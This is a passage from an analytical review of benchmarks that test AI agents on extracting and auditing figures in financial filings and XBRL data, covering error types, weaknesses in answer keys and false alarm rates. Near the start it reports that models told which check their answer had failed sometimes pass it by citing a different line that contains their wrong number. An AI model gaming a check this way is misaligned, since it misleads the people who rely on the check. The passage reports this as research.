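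If the agent extracts last year's figures, all three checks pass because the values are numbers, last year's balance sheet also balanced, and every figure appears in the filing. A scale error can also pass the consistency check. If the agent records every amount as thousands when the filing reports millions, both sides of the balance sheet shrink by the same factor and remain equal.

If the agent misreads only receivables, the assets no longer add up to the stated total, and the loop sends the answer back. Consistency checks therefore remove isolated errors more readily than errors that affect a whole table, which may be one reason the remaining errors cluster. To catch the copied column, the system would have to compare the column's date with the one requested.

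Retrying can even turn an error that the checks catch into one that they miss. In one setup, Nandula had a program tell small models which check their answer had failed and let them answer once more. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 3.9 points, but the number of wrong answers that passed every check did not fall for any of the ten models, and it rose significantly for four. With Microsoft's Phi-4, 16 of 177 retried answers became wrong answers that passed. When a check requires supporting text, a model can pass it by finding a different line that contains its wrong number.

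Checks help more when they contain knowledge the model failed to apply. In *Structuring the Unstructured*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) added rules about units, fiscal periods and adjusted figures to a system based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On 1,200 filings, F1 rose from 84.7% to 91.2%, and unit errors fell from 7.2% to 2.3%. Most of the researchers work for LinqAlpha, which built the system, so they had an interest in a large gain.

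The gain was much smaller in *FinReporting* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026). Its program takes 18 standard items from US companies' XBRL data, then a language model checks the results and can repair missing values. Accuracy was 90.2%, compared with 89.4% for a simpler pipeline, while the share of fields sent to a person for review rose from 5.6% to 15.6%. Accuracy was about 90% with each of six models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2. A better model evidently couldn't make up for errors in the earlier steps, at least under rules that let it change so little.

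### The kinds of failure

Kulkarni and Kulkarni examined 500 errors by hand, 125 from each arrangement. They mention 12 kinds of failure, but their table lists only the ten most common.

| Share of each arrangement's errors (%) | Sequential | Parallel | Supervised | Self-correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to link data in different tables | 28.4 | 12.1 | 14.3 | 8.7 |
| Full year confused with quarter | 18.2 | 17.8 | 12.1 | 6.4 |
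| Wrong unit or scale | 14.7 | 14.2 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Proxy statement confused with 10-K | 9.3 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Errors with restated figures | 8.1 | 9.4 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| Misread vesting terms in executive pay | 7.6 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 8.4 |
| Text cut off because the input was too long | 5.8 | 14.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Failed coordination between agents | 0.0 | 8.1 | 12.4 | 14.2 |
| Invented value | 4.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
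| Wrong reading of an ambiguous passage | 3.0 | 4.3 | 15.4 | 39.3 |

The self-correcting arrangement makes more errors on ambiguous passages than the sequential one, even though it makes fewer errors overall. The percentages are shares of each arrangement's total errors, so multiplying them by the overall error rates gives about 0.3 such errors per 100 fields in the sequential arrangement and 2.2 in the self-correcting one. All other errors together fell from 9.4 to 3.5 per 100. Kulkarni and Kulkarni explain that the loop can switch back and forth between two readings of an unclear passage and sometimes settle on the less likely one. It might be better to stop the loop after the reading changes a second time and show both readings to a person.

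These frequencies are rough at best. The percentages for the ten kinds add up to 100% in every column, which leaves nothing for the other two. Only three of the 40 percentages correspond to a whole number of errors out of 125; 28.4%, for example, would be 35.5 errors. A simple count can't have produced this table, though Kulkarni and Kulkarni may have weighted the cases.

### How strong the study is

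With 10,000 filings, chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference of 0.04 in F1. The scoring rules are a bigger concern.

Kulkarni and Kulkarni counted a number as correct if it was within 2% of the answer, twice the 1% tolerance in Daloopa's chatbot test. Errors this small can grow in later calculations. If an agent reported Northfold's revenue as 510 instead of 500, it would be marked correct, but subtracting the correct costs of 450 would give a profit of 60 instead of 50, which is 20% too high. An agent could also take a number from the wrong year's column and be marked correct, because many items change by less than 2% in a year.

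Other tests are stricter. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington et al., 2026) offers a standard tolerance of 0.1% for amounts. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of longer financial tasks, gives an answer full marks for numerical accuracy only if all its historical values match the SEC filings exactly. An answer based on the wrong filing or period doesn't reach the check for numerical accuracy.

In *Resolving the Missing Financial Data Crisis*, Nair and Shraga (2026) gave a model credit only if it correctly identified the value, the fiscal year, and whether the figure covered the whole company. The best F1 was 83.3% for cash but only 42.1% for credit facilities, which companies usually describe in dense paragraphs. The open models they tested were small or old, so strict marking alone doesn't explain the low scores. Strict marking is still sensible for filings, because reporting a figure under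 the wrong year is an error even if the number is correct.

Part of the answer key in the 10,000-filing study came from companies' own XBRL tags. *Improving the Completeness and Comparability of Segment Disclosures* (2026) points out that such tags can differ from the figures in the filing. Financial professionals also annotated filings, but they may have consistently resolved ambiguous cases in ways that favoured one arrangement over another.

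The paper's summary also contradicts its detailed results. The summary gives the supervised arrangement an F1 of 0.921, while the detailed results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet give 0.929. More seriously, according to the summary, a cheaper hybrid recovers 89% of the self-correcting loop's gain at 1.15 times the sequential cost. In the detailed results, the hybrid scored 0.924 and cost $0.148 per filing, which is about 53% of the gain at 0.79 times the sequential cost. The hybrid still looks like a good bargain, but anyone choosing a system should use the detailed results and test them on their own filings.

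### Newer results

Later models still failed when asked for many fields. Ferguson and colleagues asked six models from late 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to extract 369 fields from each of seven filings (10-Ks and 10-Qs). None of the 42 attempts produced valid output, mostly because of formatting. Nineteen responses were empty, and 20 had a stray comma that strict software rejects. A program could have removed the commas, though the values might still have been wrong. Human annotators needed eight hours per filing to prepare the reference answers.

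Agents that write and run their own programs now do much better on long outputs. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) tested such agents on 100 artificial documents with an average of 1,441 values each. A program generated both the documents and the answer key, so the key did not depend on anyone's reading of the documents.

| Agent | Average F1 | Perfect documents | Cost per page |
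|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 93.1% | 61 of 100 | $0.41 |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 59 of 100 | $0.95 |

Astra had the higher F1 but slightly fewer perfect documents. Opus's imperfect documents tended to be worse, with an average F1 of about 82%, compared with 91% for Astra's. At these prices, processing a 100-page 10-K would cost $41 or $95, although an ordinary filing might need less work per page.

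Zhang and colleagues kept making the documents harder until few or none of their pilot systems extracted them perfectly, and only some of the documents concern finance. The 61% is therefore not an estimate of how many 10-Ks an agent would get entirely right. The researchers also work for LlamaIndex, which sells one of the extraction services they tested.

In one of their documents, a single oversight can make an agent get 308 of 3,986 fields wrong. The document imitates a Form 13F, the quarterly report in which large investment managers list their holdings for the SEC, and includes several amendments. According to a note on page 2, a restatement replaces all earlier tables, and a ticked box on page 30 marks the third amendment as a restatement. An agent that misses this and uses the original table will, for example, report one holding as 181,170 instead of 164,865. Checking the format and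 searching the text for the number would not reveal the mistake, because each outdated value is in the right format and appears in the document.

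## Finding known errors in tagged data: FinAuditing and Herculean

Unlike the checks described so far, which run on an agent's output, the XBRL US Data Quality Committee's checks run on the filings themselves. Two groups of researchers have turned the error messages from these checks into tests for AI. In *FinAuditing*, Wang and colleagues gave language models a long extract from a filing and asked about the error in it. In *Herculean*, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave agents tools and a similar task. The best scores for correcting a faulty figure were 14% in *FinAuditing* and 55% in *Herculean*. Neither score is a good measure of how well AI can audit a filing, partly because of limits on what the committee's rules can establish.

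### Rules that find tagging errors

The committee publishes its rules free of charge after a round of public comment, and makers of filing software build them into their products. XBRL US's *Approved Validation Rules* listed 196 of them in June 2026. Each rule is fixed logic, so the same filing always produces the same messages. Four examples, applied to Northfold, give an idea of the range:

- Total assets have to equal liabilities plus equity.
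- Some concepts cannot have negative values. Northfold would get a message if it tagged its equipment purchase as −35 instead of 35.
- A label has to suit its axis, which is XBRL's name for a dimension such as geography. "Canada" is a valid label on the geographic axis but not on the one for types of product.
- Relations between tags have to agree with the US GAAP taxonomy, the official dictionary of tags. Northfold would get a message if it made total assets a component of receivables, instead of the reverse.

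Pryde reports in *XBRL US Data Quality Committee* that the committee also works with the SEC to build its US GAAP rules into EDGAR's own checks. Many errors still reach the public record. Wang and colleagues collected 4,545 of the committee's messages about 372 companies from 2020 to 2024.

The committee's calculation rule is narrower than the plain arithmetic check in XBRL software, which raises false alarms when a period is incomplete or a statement uses dimensions. According to XBRL US's *FS Calculation Check with Non Dimensional Data* (2022), the rule avoids both problems by checking only the current period in statements without dimensions. Any remaining differences should be real errors, meaning that a component is missing from the tagged relations or doesn't belong there, or that the statement itself doesn't add up.

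The rule raises fewer false alarms but misses more errors, and would ignore a mistake in Northfold's 2024 column. The plain check also misses some errors. Under the original XBRL standard, software skips a calculation if any of its figures appears twice in the tagged data, according to XBRL International's *Requirements for Calculations 1.1*. If Northfold tagged its revenue of 500 in the income statement and again in a note, the plain check on gross profit would not run.

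### One calculation check by hand

The committee's example message concerns a company that makes and sells mortgage loans. The company tagged its cash from operations for the first half of 2021 as $16.373 million and linked 14 components to that total. Amounts in the table are in thousands of dollars.

| Component | As linked | With loan payments subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Net income | 8,736 | 8,736 |
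| Proceeds from selling mortgage loans | 54,006 | 54,006 |
| Payments for making mortgage loans | 50,368 | (50,368) |
| Depreciation and similar items | 2,549 | 2,549 |
| Change in other operating liabilities | 2,405 | 2,405 |
| Nine smaller items | (755) | (755) |
| Sum of components | 117,309 | 16,573 |
| Reported total | 16,373 | 16,373 |

The rule adds the components as the company linked them, gets 117,309, and produces a message because this differs from 16,373. It does not establish which number is wrong. An accountant would quickly notice that the first column counts money paid out for new loans as money coming in. The company may have tagged the payment as a negative number and also given it a weight of −1, so the two minus signs cancelled, or it may have tagged the payment as a positive number and given it a weight of +1.

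Subtracting the payments removes almost all of the difference, leaving 200. A missing component of −200 would explain the remainder. So would the restricted-stock expense of 100, one of the nine smaller items, if the company had subtracted it instead of adding it, though companies normally add this expense back because paying staff in stock takes no cash. Someone would have to check the filing to find out. In any case, the reported total is probably right and the tagging is probably wrong.

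### What FinAuditing asked

Wang and colleagues kept the nine most frequent types of message, about 60% of the total, and retrieved the 218 corresponding filings. GPT-4o-mini converted the messages into questions and answers, and people reviewed half of the results. This produced 1,102 cases in three tasks. Thirteen models then attempted the cases without tools: GPT-4o, ten open general-purpose models, and two open models trained for finance.

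| Task | Cases | What the model had to do | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tag | 330 | List the tags that are in error | DeepSeek-V3: at least one right tag in 12.4% of cases |
| Wrong relation | 440 | Choose which of three errors affects two given tags | GPT-4o: 91.8% |
| Recomputation | 332 | Give the reported value and the value it should have been | Fin-o1-14B: 13.9% |

The wrong-tag score is low even though a model could list up to 20 tags and needed only one right answer among them. DeepSeek-V3 gave one in 41 of the 330 cases and GPT-4o in 30. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on surface similarity between terms instead of working out which tags the context allows.

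The question was also vague, because the printed prompt asks for erroneous concepts without defining an error. Nearly half of the messages in this group came from a rule about tags that appear on a statement but belong to no calculation. Such a tag can still be the right name for its number. A model that read the prompt naturally and looked for misnamed figures would have been looking for the wrong thing in these cases. It would also have received no credit for finding a misused tag that the message behind the case did not mention.

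GPT-4o's 91.8% is less impressive than it looks, because the model was told that the two tags were in error. It only had to identify which of three errors it was: a reversed parent and child, a child under an unsuitable parent, or an invalid combination of axis and label. The tags' names help with the last, since they end in "Axis" and "Member" (the technical term for a label), but most models still did very badly on it. Eight of the 13 models scored below a third overall, less than a program could get by always giving the most common answer.

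### A doubtful answer key for recomputation

For recomputation, a model had to give two numbers that both matched the answer key exactly. Fin-o1-14B, one of the finance models, did so in 46 of 332 cases.

Wang and colleagues took the "correct" value from the rule's message. For the calculation rule, this is the sum of the components as the company linked them. If the mortgage lender's filing were a test case, the answer key would list its cash from operations as $117.309 million. A model that detected the misplaced sign and correctly answered $16.373 million would be marked wrong, while a model that only added up the column would be marked right. The scores therefore measure agreement with the rule's arithmetic, which doesn't always produce the true figure.

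The rule on negative values, which produced 368 of the 830 messages (44%) in the recomputation group, causes a different problem. The key is the reported number without its minus sign, but the printed instruction is to compute a value from calculation relations, or answer 0 if the model can't compute one. A number with the wrong sign may have no components to add up, so a model that followed the instruction literally would answer 0 and fail.

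If the 332 cases have roughly the same mix as the messages, a short program that looked up each value and removed any minus sign would score about 44%, three times the best model's score. Wang and colleagues do not report scores by rule, so the program's actual score could be quite different. Still, a test on which such a program might outscore the models probably measures knowledge of the committee's conventions as much as reasoning about accounts.

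### Format errors and the 512-token limit

A language model checked the recomputation answers for format, extraction and calculation errors, in that order, and recorded only the first failure. For most of the tested models, 70–83% of failures were calculation errors and about 10–27% were extraction errors. The tested models could usually find the number but not calculate what it should have been.

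By contrast, about 71% of Fin-o1-14B's answers had the wrong format, and only 9% had calculation errors. Nearly half of the 29% in the right format were correct. Qwen3-32B and Fin-R1 also had very high rates of format errors.

One plausible cause is the output limit of 512 tokens, or very roughly 400 words. That is ample for two numbers in the required format, but all three of these models normally reason at length before they answer. If a model uses all 512 tokens on reasoning, it never gives an answer, and the grader records a format error.

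The other two tasks support this explanation. Fin-o1-14B and Qwen3-32B scored exactly zero on both, even though one required only a choice among three labels, where random guessing would get about a third right. A larger model from the same family as Qwen3-32B, in a version that answers without long reasoning, scored 62.7%. Size can't explain the difference, because Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 28% and is smaller than both models that scored zero.

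Wang and colleagues describe the format errors as a failure to follow instructions and do not test the effect of the 512-token limit. Rerunning the three models with several thousand tokens would be an easy way to test this. Fin-o1-14B might then score much higher than 13.9%, though probably not as high as "nearly half", because the cases it finished in 512 tokens were presumably easier. The limit matters much less for models that answer directly, such as GPT-4o, and they also did badly at recomputation.

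### Giving agents tools

Peng and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FinAuditing, built 67 new recomputation cases from 50 filings. They again used the committee's messages to choose filings, but did not show the messages to the agents. Auditing is one of four tasks in their benchmark; the others are trading, hedging and writing market reports.

An agent received a filing's name, a tag and a period. It had tools to search for tags, look up reported facts, read definitions, and list a total's components with their weights. It then submitted the reported value and the correct value, and a program compared both with the answer key. If the agent found no inconsistency, it was supposed to submit the same number twice.

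For the mortgage lender's filing, an agent that made one tool call at a time would use 18 of the 25 turns allowed: one to fetch the assignment, one for the reported total, one for the list of components, 14 for their values and one to submit. A total with 22 or more components would exceed the limit unless the agent made several calls at once. The tools did not include a calculator, so the model had to do the addition itself.

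The experiment tested six backbone models in each of five agent frameworks, the software that runs the model in a loop. ReAct is a minimal loop that alternates between reasoning and tool calls. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Hermes and OpenClaw are general-purpose open-source agents. Each of the 30 combinations ran three times.

| Accuracy (%) | ReAct | Claude Code | Codex | Hermes | OpenClaw |
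|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49.3 | 54.7 | 50.7 | 51.7 | 52.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.8 | 44.3 | 45.3 | 43.8 | 48.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 17.4 | 42.3 | 37.3 | 46.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9 | 26.4 | 33.3 | 32.8 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 28.9 | 25.4 | 29.4 | 29.4 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28.4 | 13.9 | 28.4 | 30.8 | 25.4 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code scored highest, at 54.7%. With only 67 cases, the margin of error is about 12 points either way, and repeating the same cases three times does little to reduce it. The leading combinations are therefore too close to rank with confidence.

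GPT-5.4 scored only about two points higher on average than Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, even though GPT-5.4 is far more capable at most tasks. One possible explanation is that some cases only require reversing a sign, which a small model can do, while the rest depend on conventions that GPT-5.4 did not guess. Another is that the answer key, like FinAuditing's, rejects some sensible answers. Peng and colleagues say they follow FinAuditing's approach to evaluation, but they don't break down the results by rule, which would show whether either explanation is right.

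### What the framework changes

With DeepSeek-V3.2, accuracy ranged from 15.9% in the ReAct agent framework to 46.8% in OpenClaw. The model, tools and cases were the same, so an accuracy figure for DeepSeek-V3.2 on auditing is nearly meaningless without the name of the framework. Most of the difference comes from runs that ended without a valid answer.

| DeepSeek-V3.2 (%) | Correct | No valid answer | Wrong reported value | Wrong recomputed value | Correct, as a share of valid answers |
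|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 15.9 | 59.2 | 0.0 | 24.9 | 39.0 |
| Claude Code | 17.4 | 40.8 | 0.0 | 41.8 | 29.4 |
| Hermes | 37.3 | 15.4 | 1.0 | 46.3 | 44.1 |
| Codex | 42.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 55.7 | 42.5 |
| OpenClaw | 46.8 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 50.7 | 47.5 |

Peng and colleagues call the cases in the second column structural errors. These include badly formatted numbers and cases where the agent ran out of turns, tokens or time, or stopped without submitting. Among valid answers, the gap between ReAct and OpenClaw shrinks from 31 points to 8.5. Even this comparison isn't quite fair, since the cases that ReAct failed to finish may have been harder than the others.

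The pattern holds across the six backbones, though less strongly. On average, ReAct gave no valid answer in 21.7% of cases and Claude Code in 12.6%, compared with 5.4% for Hermes, 2.9% for OpenClaw and 1.0% for Codex. Codex and OpenClaw almost always gave two numbers, and nearly all their failures were wrong recomputed values. The framework can also affect the calculation. With Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Code nearly always submitted an answer, but 84% of its answers had the right reported value and the wrong recomputed one.

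Some of the effect may come from how the agents connect to other companies' models. Claude Code reached those models through a translation layer. It always gave a valid answer with Anthropic's own Sonnet 5, but failed to give one in 23% of cases with GPT-5.4. Codex also needed an extra layer to reach the DeepSeek and Qwen models but had no such trouble, so a translation layer doesn't always cause failures.

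Peng and colleagues emphasise how much the framework matters, but in their table it seems to matter much less with the better models. The accuracy gap between the best and worst framework was 31 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 17 for Qwen3.5-9B, but only 4 to 7 points for the other four backbones. With Sonnet 5, the minimal ReAct loop scored highest. The gap between the best and worst backbone, by contrast, was at least 22 points in every framework. No framework was best at everything, and Claude Code ranked first in trading but last in auditing.

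As with Claude's caution in FinRetrieval, accuracy alone does not distinguish missing answers from wrong ones. Software can detect that an agent submitted nothing and run it again, but a wrong recomputed value looks just like a right one. ReAct with DeepSeek-V3.2 produced a wrong number in 25% of cases, compared with 52% for OpenClaw, so it is not the worst option in the table by this measure.

### Why 14% and 55% do not show progress

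Too much changed between the two tests to conclude that tools raised accuracy from 13.9% to 54.7%, or that AI became four times better at auditing within a year.

| | FinAuditing | Herculean |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 332 | 67, from a separate collection |
| Access to the filing | One prompt, averaging about 36,000 tokens | Tools for looking up facts and relations |
| Output limit | 512 tokens in total | 8,000 tokens per response, up to 25 turns |
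| Sign conventions | Not mentioned in the printed instruction | Mentioned |
| Grader | Language model | Program |
| Backbone models | 2024 to mid-2025 | December 2025 to June 2026 |

Tools helped with extraction. In Herculean, the share of cases that failed because of a wrong reported value was between 0% and 3.5% for every combination. This is expected, since one tool call returns the value with its period and unit, as Daloopa's database did in FinRetrieval. The tool for calculation relations also spares the agent most of the searching. The agent still has to decide which relation applies and what the discrepancy means, which is where the agents mostly failed.

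Measuring the effect of tools would require running the same backbone on the same cases with and without them. Neither test includes the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, and Peng and colleagues ran every backbone at medium reasoning effort. Current agents at full effort would probably score higher than 54.7%, although errors in the answer key would still limit any model's score.

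### No correct filings in the test

Every case in both tests began with an error message and so contains an error, which means the tests don't measure how often an agent flags correct data as wrong. An agent might recompute every faulty total perfectly and also report faults in hundreds of correct totals.

The calculation errors could help estimate how often agents would flag correct totals, but the published results do not separate two kinds of error. Suppose a filing reports a total of 100 and the answer key says it should be 90. An agent that submits 100 as both the reported and recomputed total has missed the error, but accepting the reported figure would do no harm on a correct filing. An agent that submits 100 and 83 has noticed a problem but miscalculated the total, and similar miscalculations would produce false flags on correct filings. DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code gave a wrong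 recomputed value in 40% of cases. Depending on the mix of errors, its false positive rate on correct totals could be anywhere from near zero to 40%, or even outside that range, since correct filings may be easier or harder to work through.

Where errors are rare, an agent's flags could be mostly right or nearly all wrong, depending on where in that range its rate falls. Unlike FinAuditing and Herculean, Panda's test can measure this rate because it includes clean statements. Peng and colleagues have kept the records of every run, so they could at least count how often each agent simply repeated the reported value.

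### What fixed rules leave for an agent

The committee's software had already found every error in these tests, at almost no cost and with no risk of arithmetic mistakes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix and suggest running fixed rules first, then using language models on the suspicious items. That is sensible, but it makes two of their three tasks redundant. The software's message about a faulty total already contains both the reported value and the sum of the components. Because each of the three relation errors corresponds to exactly one rule, a program could get 100% by looking up the rule's number in a three-row table.

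An agent is worth its cost only if it does something the rules can't. It might, for example, find the cause of a message. In the mortgage lender's case, the rule shows that two numbers differ by about $101 million. An agent could usefully go on to notice that the loan payments have the wrong sign, open the filing to explain the remaining $200,000, and suggest which tag or weight to change. A test of this skill would give the agent the message and compare its diagnosis with the correction the company later made.

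The other candidate is finding errors that break no rule. If Northfold swapped the tags on its interest of 6 and its tax of 14, the calculation check would still pass, because the software subtracts both and net income is still 50. Anyone who searched the data for Northfold's tax would get 6 instead of 14. An agent that compared each tag with the words beside the number could catch the swap. It could also notice a figure in management's discussion that disagrees with the income statement. FinAuditing and Herculean contain no cases of this kind.

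## Telling wrong statements from correct ones: FinVerBench

FinVerBench (Panda, May 2026) measures how often models flag correct statements as wrong, which FinAuditing and Herculean cannot measure. Nine of the 14 complete model runs flagged at least 95% of its 43 correct sets of statements. Panda's simplification of the statements and wording of the question explain much of this result, though perhaps not all of it.

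### How Panda built the test

Panda started with tagged 10-K data for 50 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and kept the 43 that used standard tags and reported the key items. A program used these data to rebuild a short balance sheet, income statement and cash flow statement for each company. The balance sheets have lines for items such as cash, receivables, inventory and equipment, but none for goodwill or short-term investments, although the totals include both. The program filled some gaps by subtraction, such as using total assets minus equity when a company did not tag its total liabilities.

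To make a wrong copy, the program changed one number by 0.5% to 20%, up or down at random. Panda sorts the changes into four kinds, and the table shows each kind applied to Northfold.

| Kind of error | What stops agreeing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Items and their total within one statement | Receivables of 77 instead of 70, so the assets add up to 337, not 330 |
| Cross-statement | The same figure in two statements | Net income of 51 on the income statement but 50 on the cash flow statement |
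| Year-over-year | Last year's figures and this year's | Cash of 42 instead of 40 for 2024, so adding the change of 5 no longer gives 45 |
| Magnitude | Anything, since any visible number can change by a set percentage | Interest of 7.2 instead of 6 |

The fourth kind depends only on size and overlaps with the others.

The full collection has 1,942 altered sets and only 43 correct ones, so a program that flagged everything would be 97.8% accurate. Panda therefore tested the models on a smaller collection, with all 43 correct sets and 62 altered ones. (Three other altered sets were dropped because the changed number did not appear on the page.) Every model got the same checklist of 15 questions, such as whether total liabilities plus total equity equal total assets. The models were instructed to flag only genuine errors and ignore small rounding differences. They had to say whether the statements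 contained an error, where it was, and why it was an error.

### Nearly everything flagged

| Model | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% | 77.5% | 60.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% | 65.1% | 65.6% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% | 64.4% | 76.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% | 60.0% | 71.1% |
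| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% | 60.2% | 75.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% | 59.8% | 74.4% |
| Seven others, each | 100% | 100% | 59.0% | 74.3% |

The seven models in the last row are GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax M2.5. They flagged all 105 sets, so their perfect recall doesn't show that they can tell wrong statements from correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 both found all 62 planted errors, and they differ only in that GPT-4.1 also flagged 41 correct statements.

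F1 is a poor measure here because the seven models that flagged everything score 74.3%, well above Gemma's 60.8%. Unlike GPT-5.5's flags, Gemma's carry some information, because it flagged half of the wrong statements but only a fifth of the correct ones. Even Gemma would be of little use on ordinary filings. If 2% of statements contained an error, about 5% of the statements it flagged would contain one.

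Newer models did no better. Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms, but the later Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged every correct statement. Panda reasonably concludes that anyone using a model for this work should test it again whenever the version or settings change. The test included none of the leading models of late 2026.

### Correct sums and a wrong conclusion

Panda read GPT-4.1's explanations for its 41 false alarms and found that 39 pointed to real differences between the visible numbers. Cisco is the clearest example. The table shows the lines GPT-4.1 added up beside the full list, which Cisco (2026) reprinted for comparison in a later 10-Q.

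| Current assets, 26 July 2025 ($ million) | Full list | Lines GPT-4.1 added |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 8,346 | 8,346 |
| Investments | 7,764 | – |
| Receivables from customers | 6,701 | 6,701 |
| Inventories | 3,164 | 3,164 |
| Financing receivables | 3,061 | – |
| Other current assets | 5,950 | – |
| Sum | 34,986 | 18,211 |

GPT-4.1 correctly calculated $18.2 billion and then reported a conflict with the stated total of $35.0 billion. The $16.8 billion difference is the sum of the three lines that the simplified statement left out, not an error in Cisco's accounts.

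The same thing could easily happen outside a test. An agent that extracts a few figures into a database and then checks whether they add up is also working from a partial list.

Incomplete subtotals like Cisco's account for only five of the 41 false alarms. The largest group, with 11, concerns operating income, and the checklist may have caused some of them. Under the checklist, operating income should equal gross profit minus operating expenses minus depreciation. Northfold has gross profit of 200 and operating expenses of 130, which already include depreciation of 20, so its operating income is 70. A model that followed the checklist would subtract the 20 again, get 50, and flag a correct statement that has no lines missing.

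Nine more false alarms concern net income, and in one of them the supposedly correct statement may have been faulty. GPT-4.1 subtracted Amazon's tax from its income before tax, got $60.9 billion, and flagged the difference from net income of $77.7 billion. Panda attributes the gap to equity-method income (Amazon's share of the profits of companies it partly owns) and other items. But the *SEGMENT INFORMATION* table in Amazon's 2025 accounts shows an equity-method loss of only $0.6 billion. It also shows operating income of $79,975 million and tax of $19,087 million, and subtracting one from the other gives the same $60.9 billion that GPT-4.1 got.

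The figure GPT-4.1 used as income before tax was therefore almost certainly operating income, which leaves out $17.3 billion that Amazon earned outside its operations. GPT-4.1 may have confused the two lines, or Panda's program may have put operating income on the wrong line. In the second case, the statement was inconsistent and the flag was right.

Another five false alarms concern the balance sheet equation. Panda had verified that assets equal liabilities plus equity in all 43 correct statements, so it's hard to see how correct arithmetic could have produced a mismatch.

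### Fifteen rules or thirty

Panda also wrote a conventional program that checks statements with fixed rules, much as the Data Quality Committee's software checks tagged data. With 15 rules, it found 52.8% of the errors in the full collection and raised no false alarms. With 30 rules, it found every error but also flagged every correct statement.

The 15 rules raised no false alarms on the correct statements because Panda chose relations that hold exactly in them. In some cases, the relations hold because the program had filled in a missing figure by subtraction. The rules caught all the cross-statement errors, but only 31% of the arithmetic errors and 14% of the year-over-year errors.

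The additional rules include relations that hold only if no lines are missing. One sets equipment purchases equal to all cash spent on investing. That is true of Northfold, which spent 35 on equipment and made no other investments. If it had also bought a competitor for 400, its investing outflow would be 435, and the rule would produce a discrepancy of 400, more than ten times the equipment purchase. Panda found discrepancies of that size in the real companies' correct statements.

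Some of the errors that the 15 rules miss may be impossible to find from the figures on the page, although Panda describes them as a gap that a model with accounting knowledge could fill. Suppose the program raised Cisco's inventory by 5%, from 3,164 to 3,322. The three visible lines fell $16.8 billion short of the total before the change, and they would fall $16.6 billion short after it. Unless another visible figure depended on inventory, neither a model nor an accountant could tell which version was right. Panda removed the cases in which the changed number was not visible, but that would not exclude a case like this, in which the number is visible but cannot be checked against another figure.

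### How decimal places gave errors away

Claude Sonnet 4 nevertheless found all 62 errors, partly because the planted numbers often looked different from the others. Adding 5% to Cisco's inventory gives 3,322.2, and the decimal stands out in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. In one of Panda's examples, a change of 0.5% turned 532 into 534.66, and Claude flagged the ".66". A few lines of code that looked for stray decimals could have come close to a perfect score without checking any of the accounting.

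Claude also made real checks. In one case it found that net income was 103,868.64 on the cash flow statement but 101,832 on the income statement, a mismatch that would be just as visible without the decimals.

Panda then rounded the planted numbers to the precision of each statement, as a company would in a real filing, and ran Claude Sonnet 4 again. This time it found 49 of the 62 errors, so its recall fell from 100% to 79%. Recall for Qwen 3 fell from 93.5% to 83.9%, while Llama 4 Maverick's stayed at 66.1%. Panda does not report complete rounded results for the other models.

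The 79% is the more realistic figure, but it is still hard to interpret. Some of the 13 missed errors may have created no contradiction in the statements, and some may have been too small to report under the prompt's instructions. But Claude may also have recognised some wrong numbers because the true ones were in its training data. Panda acknowledges that the test can't separate memory from reasoning, and S&P 500 companies' accounts are widely available online.

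Claude's false positive rate stayed at 0% after the rounding, but this adds almost no evidence because Panda rounded only the planted numbers and left the 43 correct statements unchanged.

### Small errors and material errors

Auditors judge whether a discrepancy is material, meaning that it could matter to a reasonable investor. Many use 5% as a first rule of thumb, but the SEC's Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99, which Panda cites, warns against relying on a numerical threshold alone. A very small error can be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit.

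Panda's percentages are relative to the line that changed, so they do not measure materiality. The planted error with the smallest percentage can matter more than the one with the largest. For example, a 0.5% change in Northfold's revenue is $2.5 million, or 5% of its net income, while a 20% change in its interest is $1.2 million, or 2.4% of net income.

Ignoring small differences also makes a checker miss more errors. When Panda set the rule-based program to ignore any difference below 5%, its recall fell from 52.8% to 21.5%. The change had no benefit, since the program had no false alarms to remove. It would be better for software to report small differences and let a person judge whether they are material.

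### What 43 correct statements can establish

Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms in 43 correct statements, but a system with a true false positive rate of several per cent could do the same by luck. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval. Panda uses the Wilson interval, and when there are no false alarms in n statements, its upper limit is:

3.84 / (n + 3.84)

The 3.84 is the square of 1.96, the standard multiplier for 95% confidence. With 43 statements, the upper limit is 3.84 / 46.84, or 8.2%. Putting this into the formula for precision, with 79% recall and 2% prevalence, gives:

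precision = 0.79 × 0.02 / (0.79 × 0.02 + 0.082 × 0.98) = 0.0158 / 0.0962 = 16%

The table shows what several possible rates would mean for 1,000 filings, of which 20 contain an error.

| True false positive rate | Errors flagged | Correct filings flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
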